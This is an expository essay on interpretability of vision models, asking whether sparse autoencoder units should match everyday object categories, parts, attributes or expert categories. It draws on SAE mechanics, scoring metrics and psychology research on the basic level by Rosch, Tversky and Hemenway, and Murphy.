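# Which level of human concepts should a model's interpretable units match?

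## Units, concepts and levels of abstraction

Interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside a trained model. A vision model represents a picture as long lists of numbers called activations, and a single number rarely means anything on its own. Researchers therefore rewrite the activations in terms of units that a person can study one at a time, usually by looking at the images on which each unit is active. The most common methods don't start with a list of things to find, so the units they produce can be of very different kinds.

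Take a photograph of an American robin on a lawn. The units active on it might include:

- one that fires on the beak, and on the beaks of other birds
- one that fires on the whole bird, and would fire just as well on a gull
- one that fires on the red breast
- one that fires on *Turdus migratorius*, the species, and on no other thrush
- one that follows a pattern nobody has a name for

The last of these is a real possibility. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained on unlabelled images, and found units that fire everywhere in a picture except on the main object. These "Elsewhere" units stop firing when the object is removed, so they are not background detectors. In the robin photograph, such a unit would fire on the grass around the bird, but not if someone painted the bird out. For several animal classes, including rabbit,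 fox and cat, an Elsewhere unit was among the three units that mattered most for classification.

A concept, as opposed to a unit, is a property or category that people can recognise in examples and usually name. Some researchers use the word more widely. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count any distinct, reusable piece of information as a concept, whether or not it has a natural human description. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a set of examples. On their definition, the set of inputs that activates a unit is already a concept, and a unit that fires on both tigers and cars seems mixed only when judged by human vocabulary. This is logically fair, but anyone interpreting the unit still needs words for it, and it is an open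 question whether to hope for "beak", "bird", "red", "*Turdus migratorius*" or no word at all.

### Kinds, parts and attributes

People usually describe this as a question about the right level of abstraction. Strictly, a category's level of abstraction is how inclusive it is within a hierarchy of kinds, such as animal, bird and robin. Each step down is an "is a" relation (a robin is a bird). A robin's beak belongs to a separate hierarchy of parts, where each step down is a "has a" relation (a robin has a head, and the head has a beak).

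Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987), in *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, told two such relations apart by finding a subject to which both apply and checking whether they answer different questions about it. For example, an oriole is a type of bird, has wings and is brightly coloured, and these are three different relations. They also noted that nobody is tempted to say "A robin is part of a bird."

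The two orderings also behave differently in inferences. Each is transitive on its own, as long as "part" keeps one sense, but combining them requires care. Wings are parts of birds and birds are creatures, so wings are parts of creatures, but it doesn't follow that wings are creatures. A model's unit can therefore be finer than *bird* in two ways. "Thrush" narrows the set of animals, while "head" narrows the region of the picture and leaves the set of animals unchanged. A researcher who calls a model's units "fine-grained" may mean either.

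Attributes fit in neither ordering, since a robin is not a kind of red and redness is not a part of a robin. Winston and colleagues make the same point with towers, which have height as an attribute but not as a part. Red applies to many kinds and parts, including breasts, tomatoes and fire engines. It also combines with them, which makes "red breast" an awkward case because it is an attribute of a part. People asked to list an object's properties mix parts with attributes, and some early models of human memory treated the two as a single relation.

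The line between parts and attributes is less clear for materials. Winston and colleagues count an object's material as one of six types of part, since a bike is "partly steel". In a photograph, though, material appears as a visual quality (feathery, metallic), much as colour does, so for vision models it fits better with the attributes.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces units

Most of the units discussed in this literature come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that researchers train on the activations of a larger model while keeping that model fixed. Fel and colleagues' SAE for DINOv2 provides realistic numbers for each step.

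1. An activation comes in. For one small piece of the robin photograph, DINOv2 produces a list of 768 numbers, $x$.
2. The encoder multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix and so computes one score for every unit in the dictionary, here 32,000 scores.
3. An activation rule sets almost all the scores to zero. About eight units stay active, and their values form the list $z$.
4. The decoder holds a direction for each unit, itself a list of 768 numbers. It scales each active unit's direction by that unit's value and adds the results up.
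5. The sum is the reconstruction, $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts encoder and decoder together until $\hat{x}$ comes close to $x$.

In symbols, for the standard version:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, the $W$s are the learned matrices and the $b$s are learned offsets. The quantity that training minimises, the loss, has two terms:

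$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the units' activations, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. The aim is to penalise the *number* of active units, but that number has a slope of zero almost everywhere, as Barez and colleagues explain, so gradient-based training can't use it and penalises the sum instead. An SAE could lower this sum without activating fewer units by making every activation tiny and every decoder direction enormous, so researchers usually fix the directions at length one. The penalty also lowers activations even when the thing a unit detects is clearly present.

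The TopK variant keeps the $k$ largest scores, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone, without the penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) compared it with other activation rules on language models, at 128 active units per input. At the same reconstruction error, replacing the model's activations with the TopK reconstruction harmed its predictions less than using reconstructions from the other rules. Fel and colleagues used a related method, BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active units across a batch of inputs, so a busy patch can have more than a blank one. Their reconstructions captured over 88% of the variance in the activations.

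The dictionary width is the number of units available. Researchers often give it as a multiple of the length of $x$, called the expansion factor. For example, a 768-number activation with an expansion factor of 32 gives 24,576 units. Widths range from 128 units in some vision experiments to the 32,000 above.

The loss has no term for birds, beaks or red, but it does affect how specific the units are. Suppose the activation at the robin's breast is the sum of three directions at right angles, each of length one, standing for *bird*, *breast* and *red*. Three general units, each active at 1, rebuild it perfectly at a penalty of $3\lambda$. A single dedicated red-bird-breast unit, with its direction along the sum, also rebuilds it perfectly, but it needs an activation of only $\sqrt{3}$, so the penalty drops to about $1.73\lambda$. TopK also gives the dedicated unit an advantage, since it takes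 up one of the $k$ places instead of three. However, the dedicated unit is useless for most other pictures, and a narrow dictionary has little room for it. A wider dictionary has more room, which is one way to think about feature splitting, the replacement of a broad unit by several narrower ones.

### Patches and whole images

The "small piece" of the photograph in step 1 is a patch. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, the design that DINOv2 uses. A vision transformer first cuts the image into equal squares. An image $H$ pixels high and $W$ wide, cut into squares $P$ pixels on a side, gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A 224-pixel square image with 14-pixel patches therefore has 256 patches, in a 16-by-16 grid. Each patch becomes a list of numbers, called a token. The model adds a class token, which belongs to no patch. Dosovitskiy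 and colleagues used its final state to represent the whole image. The DINOv2 version that Fel and colleagues studied also has four spare tokens, called registers, for a total of 261 tokens.

An SAE can work on the patch tokens or on a single summary of the whole image. A patch-level unit activates at particular locations, so one can lay its activations over the photograph and see whether they cover the beak or the entire bird. A whole-image unit gives only one value for the picture, so units for "contains a beak" and "contains a bird" would be hard to tell apart on ordinary bird photographs.

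Where a unit activates is less informative about its level than it seems. The layers of a transformer pass information between patches, so the token at the beak may come to hold information about the whole robin. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, point out that a unit labelled "dog" may combine evidence from the whole animal or respond mainly to fur. They tested units in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, by cropping each image twice, with the second crop shifted by one patch. The overlapping patches are identical pixel for pixel, and only their surroundings differ. Ro and colleagues class a unit as local if its activations stay on the same content and as global if they move around. Of 24,576 units in the smallest of the three CLIP models, 17,329 were local and 7,247 global. The exact split depends on a cut-off that they set from the shape of the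 distribution, and the score measures how stable a unit's position is, which is only indirect evidence of how much of the picture it draws on. Still, these results and the Elsewhere units are both good reasons not to read a unit's level off its heatmap.

The level of abstraction also depends on the layer. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports SAEs trained on six of the 24 layers in a large CLIP model. Units from early layers responded to colours and simple textures, units from middle layers to objects, and units from late layers to whole scenes. The paper uses layer 18 for its case studies because the units there matched objects well. That choice is sensible for the purpose, but a finding that the units were mostly about objects would then reflect the choice of layer.

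### Scoring a unit against a concept

To say that a unit matches "beak" or "bird", researchers compare where the unit fires with where human annotators marked the concept. Every patch (or pixel, or image) on which the unit fires is a true positive (TP) if the annotators marked it too and a false positive (FP) if they didn't. A marked patch on which the unit fails to fire is a false negative (FN). Then:

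$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of the unit's firing that falls on the concept, and recall is the share of the concept that the unit covers. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap between the unit and the annotation by the total area that either covers.

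Suppose the robin fills 40 patches, its breast fills 12, and a unit fires on 10 patches, 9 on the breast and one beside it on the wing. Against the annotation "breast", the unit has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.82. Against "bird", its precision is 1.00, since all 10 patches lie on the robin, but its recall is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.40. In a dataset that marks whole birds but no parts, the same unit would look like a poor bird detector, and its score would not reveal that a better description existed.

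F1 and IoU carry the same information about a single comparison, because

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}$$

For a single pair of masks, F1 equals $2 \cdot \text{IoU}/(1 + \text{IoU})$, so a unit whose IoU with "bird" is 0.25 has an F1 score of $0.5/1.25 = 0.4$. In image segmentation, F1 is often called the Dice score. According to *Metrics reloaded* (2022), medical imaging researchers favour Dice, computer vision researchers favour IoU, and there is no value in combining the two. This identity can fail when scores are averaged over many images, according to *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026). For example, a unit with IoUs of 0 and 1 on two images and a unit with 0.5 on both have the same mean IoU, but their mean F1 scores are 0.50 and 0.67.

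The same formulas apply to whole-image units, with images in place of patches. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) counted a unit as firing on an image whenever its activation was above zero, and looked for the best-matching unit for each annotated concept. They found two problems relevant to level. First, a combination of units may match a concept better than any single unit. "Striped belly", for example, can be spread over one unit for stripes and another for the belly region, and neither scores well alone. Second, in a wide dictionary some unit will fit almost any annotation by chance. Even an SAE with random weights scores higher as it gets wider, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the random SAE's score before they compare widths.

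The match between a unit and a concept can also depend on whether the search starts from the concept or the unit. The best unit for "robin" may be one that fires on every thrush, and a person starting from that unit would label it "thrush". Zhang and colleagues show formally that the two searches need not agree.

### Six answers

So a level gets chosen whether or not anyone chooses it. The training objective and the dictionary width affect how specific the units are, the layer and the type of token affect what they can respond to, and the annotations fix which descriptions can win. Klotz and colleagues got clearly higher matching scores with everyday object labels than with 312 detailed bird attributes, and put this down to the object labels being fewer, broader and easier to tell apart (the photographs differ too, so this isn't a clean comparison). Barez and colleagues advise treating any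 one set of SAE units as one valid approximation among several. If that is right, the activations alone will not settle which level is correct, and someone has to argue for one. Researchers could aim for any of six targets:

- Everyday object categories such as "bird", close to what psychologists call the basic level, the one at which people usually name things.
- Parts such as the beak, which recur across many kinds of object.
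- Attributes such as red, which recur across kinds and parts alike.
- Expert categories such as *Turdus migratorius*, which specialists have defined and can check.
- The model's own categories, Elsewhere units included, whether or not they have human names.
- Several levels at once, with explicit links between them, so that the beak, the robin and the bird each have a unit and the relations among them are on record.

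## The case for everyday object categories

Interpretability researchers usually assume, rather than argue, that units should match everyday object categories when they score units against datasets that label whole objects such as birds, dogs and cars. A proper argument for this target comes from psychology, but it was made about people.

### The basic level

In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) observed that the properties of things are correlated. For example, an animal with feathers is far more likely to have wings than an animal with fur. They proposed that most hierarchies of kinds have one level, the basic level, whose categories best capture these correlations. *Chair* is a basic category. Members of the superordinate category *furniture* have few properties in common, while members of the subordinate category *kitchen chair* share nearly all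 their properties with other chairs.

To test this they took nine taxonomies, each with one superordinate name, three names they expected to be basic, and six subordinates. They gave 200 students nine names each, all from the same level, and asked for every attribute the students could think of. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. Seven judges then corrected the lists, adding or removing an attribute only when all seven agreed. These are the average numbers of attributes per name:

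| Taxonomy | Superordinate | Expected basic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instrument | 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Fruit | 3 | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| Tool | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Vehicle | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| Tree | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Fish | 8 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Bird | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

In the first six rows, almost all the attributes first appear at the middle level. The judges kept no attributes for furniture in general. Chairs had attributes such as legs, a seat and a back, and *kitchen chair* added none to the list for *chair*. Vehicles fit this pattern less well, since going from *car* to more specific categories such as *sports car* added 5.1 attributes, but going from *vehicle* to *car* still added twice as many.

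The same level stood out on other measures. Students who were asked to describe the movements they make when using an object agreed on one movement for furniture, about 12 for items such as chairs, and about 12 for items such as kitchen chairs. Rosch and colleagues also traced the outlines of photographed objects, scaled them to the same size and laid one over another. Two chairs overlapped much more than a chair and a table did, and narrowing the category further increased the overlap by less. Students could name the average of two outlines from the same basic category 78% of the time. They did no better than chance at recognising an average of two different kinds of furniture as furniture, unless one of the original objects was still recognisable. This result matters especially for vision models because it suggests that chairs have something like a common shape to detect and furniture doesn't.

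People also name things at this level. Students shown pictures of 54 objects gave the basic-level name in 1,595 of 1,618 responses, though a follow-up test showed that they generally knew the broader and narrower names too. In a timed test, students heard a name, then saw a picture and decided whether the two matched. They took 535 milliseconds on average to confirm a basic-level name, 591 for a broader (superordinate) name and 659 for a narrower (subordinate) one. Three-year-olds asked which two of three pictures were "the same kind of thing" got 99% right when the matching pair shared a basic category, but 55% when it shared only a superordinate category.

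Labelling a unit is also a naming task, since someone has to find a word for what the images that activate it share. If the unit matches a basic-level category, the word is easy to find, other people will probably choose the same one, and anybody can check it against new images. The word is informative as well. Someone who learns that a unit detects birds can expect feathers, wings, a beak and about ten other features wherever it fires, whereas "animal" supports fewer predictions and "sparrow" adds little except that the bird is small and brown.

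### Birds, fish and trees

The last three rows of the table did not come out as planned. Rosch and colleagues had expected *sparrow*, *trout* and *maple* to be basic, following the anthropologist Brent Berlin, who had evidence that languages name plants at the level of the genus first. For their students, though, *bird*, *fish* and *tree* already had most of the attributes, and the movement counts pointed the same way. The basic level was one step higher than predicted. (They had no names above *bird* in the study, so they could not measure the jump from *animal* to *bird* directly.)

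They attributed this to the students living in cities and not knowing much about trees. People who live off the land in one region meet only a few species of each genus, so oaks and maples look quite distinct to them. In a field guide to all of North America, the two overlap in tree shape, leaf shape and seeds. Rosch and colleagues concluded that biological taxonomies probably allow two basic levels, and that which one applies depends on a person's knowledge. Researchers later took up this idea in work on experts.

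The anomaly makes the target harder to define. Researchers have to measure the basic level rather than count steps down a taxonomy, because *chair* and *bird* sit at different depths relative to their neighbours. The measurement holds for the people who took part. For the students Rosch tested, the everyday category for an American robin was *bird*, and *robin* was a more specific category.

### Cue validity and category utility

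A small example helps explain why the middle level does so well. It has eight animals: two robins, two crows, two beagles and two poodles. Four features belong to all the birds and to nothing else, four belong to all the dogs and to nothing else, and each of the four kinds has one feature of its own, making 12 in total.

Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level using cue validity. The cue validity of a feature $f$ for a category $c$ is $P(c \mid f)$, the probability that something belongs to the category given that it has the feature. They score a category by adding up the cue validities of its attributes. *Bird* has four attributes common to its members, each with a cue validity of 1, so it scores 4. *Robin* has those four and one of its own. Its own attribute has a cue validity of 1, but the four bird attributes each have a cue validity of only $\tfrac{1}{2}$ for *robin*, so it scores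 $1 + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 3$. *Animal* has no common attributes in this example, so it scores 0.

This gives the right answer only because the sum leaves out features that some members lack. Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, repeat the psychologist Gregory Murphy's 1982 objection that any feature is at least as good a sign of an animal as of a bird, since every bird is an animal. If the sum runs over every feature that any member has, *animal* scores 12, *bird* 6 and *robin* 3, and the broadest category always scores highest. Rosch and colleagues had seen the problem and noted that their total is not a probability. Reversing the conditional to $P(f \mid c)$, the chance that a member has the feature, generally favours the narrowest category instead.

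Corter and Gluck's alternative, category utility, asks how much a category helps someone guess features. Suppose you have to guess whether an unseen animal has feature $f$. People in such experiments tend to guess "yes" about as often as "yes" is true, so the chance of a correct "yes" is $P(f) \times P(f)$. Once you learn that the animal belongs to $c$, the chance becomes $P(f \mid c)^2$. You learn this only when the animal does belong to $c$, which happens with probability $P(c)$. The expected gain over all features is

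$$CU(c) = P(c)\sum_f \big[P(f \mid c)^2 - P(f)^2\big]$$

In their own calculations Corter and Gluck sum over every feature in the set, including those the category lacks. For *bird*, with $P(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the terms are:

- the four bird features: $4 \times (1 - \tfrac{1}{4}) = 3$
- the four dog features: $4 \times (0 - \tfrac{1}{4}) = -1$
- the robin and crow features, each present in half the birds: $2 \times (\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{16}) = \tfrac{3}{8}$
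- the beagle and poodle features: $2 \times (0 - \tfrac{1}{16}) = -\tfrac{1}{8}$

The total for *bird* is 2.25, and half of that is 1.125. For *robin*, $P(c)$ is $\tfrac{1}{4}$. The bird and dog features contribute 3 and −1, the robin's own feature adds $\tfrac{15}{16}$, and the features of the other three kinds subtract $\tfrac{3}{16}$. The total of 2.75 is higher than for *bird*, but multiplying it by $\tfrac{1}{4}$ gives a score of 0.6875. *Animal* scores 0 because everything in this world is an animal, so being told that something is an animal adds no information.

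If each kind has $m$ features of its own instead of one, the scores are

$$CU(\textit{bird}) = 1 + \tfrac{m}{8}, \qquad CU(\textit{robin}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{3m}{16}$$

and they are equal at $m = 8$. So the subordinate level overtakes only when each kind has more than eight features of its own, over twice as many as all birds share. Rosch's students were nowhere near this. Outside biology, five of the six taxonomies gained between 0.4 and 1.4 attributes at the subordinate step, on top of seven or more at the level above.

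The score of 0 for *animal* comes from the choice of world, and this dependence is a real weakness of the measure. Corter and Gluck applied the measure to attribute lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments, taking each superordinate as the whole world, and the basic level scored highest in all nine cases. When they added an invented rival superordinate that shared no features with the first, the basic level scored highest in five of the nine, and *fruit* beat *apple*, *peach* and *grapes*. They replied that such a rival is unrealistic, and that *apple* and *peach* scored highest again once the two superordinates shared just two features. That seems fair, but the result still depends on what else is in the world, and it is not obvious what to include for a model trained on photographs of nearly everything.

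Category utility also depends on whose features we count. Rosch's came from students who had a minute or two to write them down. A vision model trained to tell beagles from poodles may represent far more than eight features that separate them, and category utility computed over the model's features could well be highest at the level of the breed.

SAE training does not optimize for category utility either. Suppose the 12 features are perpendicular directions of length one, and an animal's activation is the sum of its five features. An SAE with only two units does best with one for birds and one for dogs, which together recover 90% of each activation's squared length. With four units, it can have one for each kind and reconstruct every animal perfectly with a single active unit. The factor $P(c)$ in category utility penalizes narrow categories however many categories there are, while in an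 SAE only a shortage of units limits them. The argument for the basic level is therefore about which descriptions are useful to people, and it doesn't settle whether an SAE will learn units that match them.

### Penguins and quick glances

One objection psychologists have raised to the basic level is that people don't always recognise objects at that level first. They recognise a penguin as a penguin faster than as a bird, because it looks so unlike a typical bird. In 1984, Jolicoeur, Gluck and Kosslyn introduced the term "entry level" for the level at which people first recognise an object. This is usually the basic level, but it can be more specific for unusual members of a category. Rosch and colleagues had already suggested that people probably recognise a flamingo as a flamingo before they recognise it as a bird, and a beanbag chair as a beanbag chair before they recognise it as a chair.

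So this amends the case for everyday categories more than it refutes it, but it complicates scoring. A unit that fires on every bird except penguins would lose recall if scored against "bird", but would score perfectly against the names people actually use, since they call a penguin a "penguin". An evaluator who wants to match everyday categories would have to label each image with its entry-level name, and those labels would come from more than one level of the hierarchy.

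The other objection is that people recognize animals faster than they recognize dogs or birds, so if the basic level is the one recognized first, *animal* looks more basic than *dog*. Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009), in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, flashed photographs for 26 milliseconds and asked people to lift a finger from a pad if they saw a target. The target was any animal in some blocks and a bird or a dog in others, and across participants the same photographs were used in both tasks. People took 40 to 65 milliseconds longer to respond to "bird" or "dog" than to "animal". *Ultra Rapid Object Categorization* (2013) also found a clear advantage for the superordinate level in a fast forced choice, after controlling how similar the categories were. The 20 participants in *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required*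 (2025) were likewise faster and more accurate at the superordinate level.

How fast people recognize a category depends heavily on which pictures they have to reject. In the first experiments of Macé and colleagues, half the non-targets in the "dog" task were other animals. When they removed these, people responded to "dog" as fast as to "animal". This doesn't support the basic level, because with no other animals present, any sign of an animal is enough to say "dog". Rosch's original timings have the same weakness, because the false names always came from a different superordinate category, so a student who heard "chair" never had to reject a table. Neither set of results clearly shows which category the visual system reaches first.

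A further reply is that speed was never the theory's main claim. Rosch explained in a later chapter, *Principles of Categorization*, that the theory is about the categories a culture forms and puts into its language, not how adults process them. This is a good reply, but the same chapter still suggests that people may first recognise objects at the basic level, and the rapid experiments do count against that. Those experiments don't undermine the attribute lists or the naming results, which matter more for interpretability because whoever labels a unit has plenty of time and needs a word. Macé and colleagues point out that the studies that found a basic-level advantage all involved words to some degree, whereas lifting a finger, as participants did in the rapid experiments, hardly involves them.

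### Human judgements and vision models

All of this evidence is about people. The largest comparison with vision models is *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*). It uses an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three images and picks the one that fits least. A model's choice is the image left over once the two with the most similar representations are paired. The paper's new dataset, Levels, has three types of triplet: coarse ones from broadly different categories, fine ones from a single category, and ones that test the boundary between categories. There were 473 participants, according to the preprint (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024).

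Guessing would match the majority human choice 33% of the time. On coarse triplets, the models matched it between 36% (an ordinary image classifier) and 57% (DINOv2) of the time, while people agreed with each other 62% of the time. On fine triplets, most models scored between 46% and 58%, compared with 66% for people. On boundary triplets, classifiers and models trained on images with text scored between 82% and 94%, close to or above the human score of 89%.

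The models did best at telling categories apart and worst at relating broad groups. In one classifier, pictures of lizards lay close to pictures of some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Success at telling categories apart doesn't necessarily show a preference for everyday categories, because a dataset's classes needn't be everyday ones. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that Muttenthaler and colleagues used for training, has separate classes for many breeds of dog.

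They then tried to close the gap by adjusting a large "teacher" model to imitate a collection of 4.7 million human odd-one-out judgements, having it judge ten million new triplets of ImageNet photographs, and training other models to reproduce its answers. These models' agreement with people on coarse triplets rose to 66–69%, higher than people's agreement with one another. Agreement on fine triplets rose less, to 59–63%. In the models' representations, images from the same basic category moved closer together, images from the same superordinate category moved somewhat closer, and images from different superordinate categories moved apart. The retrained models also did better in 32 of 40 tests of classifying images after a single example per class.

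These results support the idea that human categories are worth having in a model. They support the basic level less strongly, because the largest deficit and the largest improvement were both above it, and Muttenthaler and colleagues argue for representing the whole hierarchy. They also tested models trained on Ecoset, a collection of about 1.5 million photographs sorted into 565 everyday categories, and those models had severe difficulty matching human judgements. This counts against targeting everyday categories, since training on everyday labels evidently isn't enough to produce human-like similarities. However, the study compares complete representations, so a model could match human judgements, or fail to, with units at any level.

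Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested more directly whether models that take in images and produce text use the basic level. They found no earlier work on the question. They took 50 photographs from each of Ecoset's 565 categories and asked two open models from 2024, Llama 3.2 11B and Molmo 7B-D, to describe the main subject "in minimal words". A response counted as basic if it contained Ecoset's name for the category. By this measure, Llama used the basic level for 60% of the images and Molmo for 52%.

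Because both figures exceed 50%, Sawyer and colleagues conclude that the models share the human preference. That threshold is hard to defend. It is too strict for showing that the basic name is the most common of the three, since just over a third of the responses could be enough. But Rosch's students used the basic name over 98% of the time, though for other pictures, so 50% is much too lenient if the aim is to match people. The word matching also errs in both directions. It counts "sports car" as basic because it contains "car", and it counts a synonym or a plain mistake as a failure to use the basic level.

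They also asked the models to answer as experts, and the basic-level rate fell to 54% for Llama and 49% for Molmo. The published test statistic for Llama's drop is 77, but the standard formula applied to the published counts gives about 14, which is still far beyond chance. A more serious problem is that the expert prompt makes the model state its profession twice before describing the image, within the same 30-token limit, so some answers may have ended before naming the object.

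Even a flawless version of this experiment would not show whether a model has units for everyday categories. These models learned to describe pictures from text that people wrote, which uses everyday words like "bird". A model could learn to use that word without having a bird unit, by combining units for beaks, feathers and wings.

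## The case for parts

If a model can recognise a bird by combining units for beaks, feathers and wings, perhaps those are the units to look for, and "bird" is only a name for their usual arrangement. Parts also have a location in the image, so anyone can check whether a unit fires on a beak, for example. They recur across objects too, so a single wheel unit would serve for cars, bicycles and prams. A psychological argument for parts is that everyday categories are useful largely because of the parts their members share.

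### Parts in people's lists

Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, sorted the attributes that Rosch's students had listed into parts and non-parts. An attribute counted as a part if it was a segment smaller than the whole, it fit the frame "has a", and most of a group of untrained judges called it a part. A saw has a handle, a blade and teeth, but "cuts" and "sharp" don't fit the frame. In the six taxonomies of objects, parts made up 20% of the attributes at the superordinate level (furniture), 64% at the basic level (chair) and 60% at the subordinate level (kitchen chair).

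Multiplying these percentages by the average list lengths that Rosch and colleagues reported gives about 0.3 parts for a superordinate name, 5.6 for a basic name and 6.2 for a subordinate one. The number of other attributes rises more gradually, from about 1.3 to 3.1 to 4.1. So nearly all the parts appear at the basic level, and more specific categories differ mostly in other ways. The list for *apple*, for example, has three parts (stem, core and skin) and three other attributes (juicy, round, grows on trees). *Delicious apple* adds red, crisp, shiny and tasty, but no parts.

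The 20% figure is fragile because it rests on only about ten attributes across all six superordinates. Before judges corrected the students' lists, the shares were 38%, 66% and 58%. The students also listed more parts for basic names than for subordinate ones, although a kitchen chair has at least as many parts as a chair. Presumably people don't mention legs when every alternative has them too. Tversky and Hemenway also counted materials, such as the wood of a guitar, as parts. Materials made up 9% of the parts, so counting them as non-parts would lower the overall share only from 58% to about 53%.

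Part names also differ from most attribute names in that they describe both appearance and function. A handle is long, thin and about the size of a hand, and it is for grasping. "Red" describes only how a thing looks, and "used for fixing" only what it does. Labeling a unit "handle" therefore conveys a lot in one word, but some of it may be wrong about the model, because a unit can fire on every handle in a set of photographs without representing anything about grasping.

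Tversky and Hemenway proposed that parts explain why so many measures pick out the same level. Parts largely determine an object's outline, and people direct most of their actions at parts (they sit on the seat and pull the handle), so categories whose members share parts also share shapes and movements. Living things were a harder test, because members of even broad biological categories have parts in common. Tversky and Hemenway reported that many more parts appear at the basic level for living things too, taking *bird*, *fish*, *tree* and *flower* as basic.

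### Murphy's artificial categories

All of this is a correlation. Murphy (1991), in *Parts in object concepts*, asked whether people need shared parts to form a basic level, and since he could find no natural taxonomy without them, he made one. He cut 16 roughly rectangular figures out of coloured paper and arranged them in a hierarchy with nonsense names:

- At the top level, the figures differed only in colour: blue or yellow against red or green.
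- At the middle level, they differed in their edges and in the marks inside them. A LAR had a wavy edge and solid squares, and a TIS had a straight edge and wavy lines.
- At the lowest level, they differed in one detail, such as size or whether the stripes ran vertically or horizontally.

Members of each middle category therefore shared many features, as chairs do, but almost none of these were parts. Murphy moved the internal marks between figures so that people wouldn't see them as fixed parts. The middle level still behaved like a basic level. People listed many more attributes for it than for the top level and confirmed its names fastest, and the similarity ratings also supported this.

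Two further experiments used drawings of invented tools, which did have parts. When Murphy gave each middle-level category its own colours and markings, the middle level's speed advantage over the lowest level grew. When he put such features at the top level instead, the middle level lost its advantage over the top. He concluded that parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a basic level.

Tversky and Hemenway (1991), in *Parts and the basic level in natural categories and artificial stimuli*, replied that the paper figures looked like postage stamps. The figures had no function and all had the same general shape, whereas real basic categories differ in shape and members of real superordinates have mostly functions in common. If the figures resembled natural categories at all, even their top level was more like a set of subordinates. On the tools, they argued that painting all chairs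 green with red stripes would make an armchair harder to tell from a kitchen chair, which would slow people down at the lowest level without making *chair* any more basic.

In *More on parts in object concepts* (1991), Murphy accepted that the figures were unnatural and that someone should repeat the study with better ones. But he pointed out that the figures had produced the usual basic-level results on three measures, so whatever they lacked could not be essential to those results. He also said that the ease of telling categories apart was his own explanation. On his account, a category is basic when it is informative (its members share many features) and distinctive (they differ from the members of neighbouring categories). Parts often make a category informative and distinctive, but colours and textures can too.

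I can't see a good answer to this as a point about causes. Category utility also fits Murphy's account better, because it treats a beak and a colour the same way. However, both sides agree that natural basic categories usually have distinctive parts, and vision models learn from photographs of natural things, so parts are still a good guide to where everyday categories lie. The experiments only remove one reason to expect a learning system, human or artificial, to favour parts over other equally informative features.

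### Finding parts by shape

The judges in these studies already knew words for parts, such as "handle" and "leg". But a visual system has to find parts before it can name them, and two theories from the 1980s describe how it might do so.

The first is a rule by Donald Hoffman and Whitman Richards, who proposed that vision cuts objects at concave creases. It starts from a fact of geometry. If you push one solid into another, say a carrot into a snowball, the surfaces almost always meet in an inward crease. An inward crease is therefore evidence that two pieces meet there. On natural objects the crease is often rounded, so the rule looks for the place where the surface bends inward most sharply. For an outline, let $\kappa(s)$ be the curvature at position $s$, positive where the outline bulges out and negative where it dents in. The boundaries between parts are then at points where

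$$\kappa(s) < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \kappa \text{ has a local minimum at } s$$

The rule needs no knowledge of the object. It also explains why people divide the same contour differently in the picture that looks like either a vase or two faces. Those who see the faces divide it into forehead, nose and lips, while those who see the vase divide it into a bowl, a stem and a base. Switching from one to the other reverses which side of the contour is the object, so every bulge becomes a dent and the dividing points move.

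The rule gives points on the outline but doesn't determine which points to join to make a cut. It also finds too many boundaries. It marks one on the concave inner side of a banana, for example, though people don't see a banana as two parts. And it misses parts that have no crease around them. It can find a robin's beak, which meets the head at a crease, but not its breast, which is a patch of colour on a smooth body.

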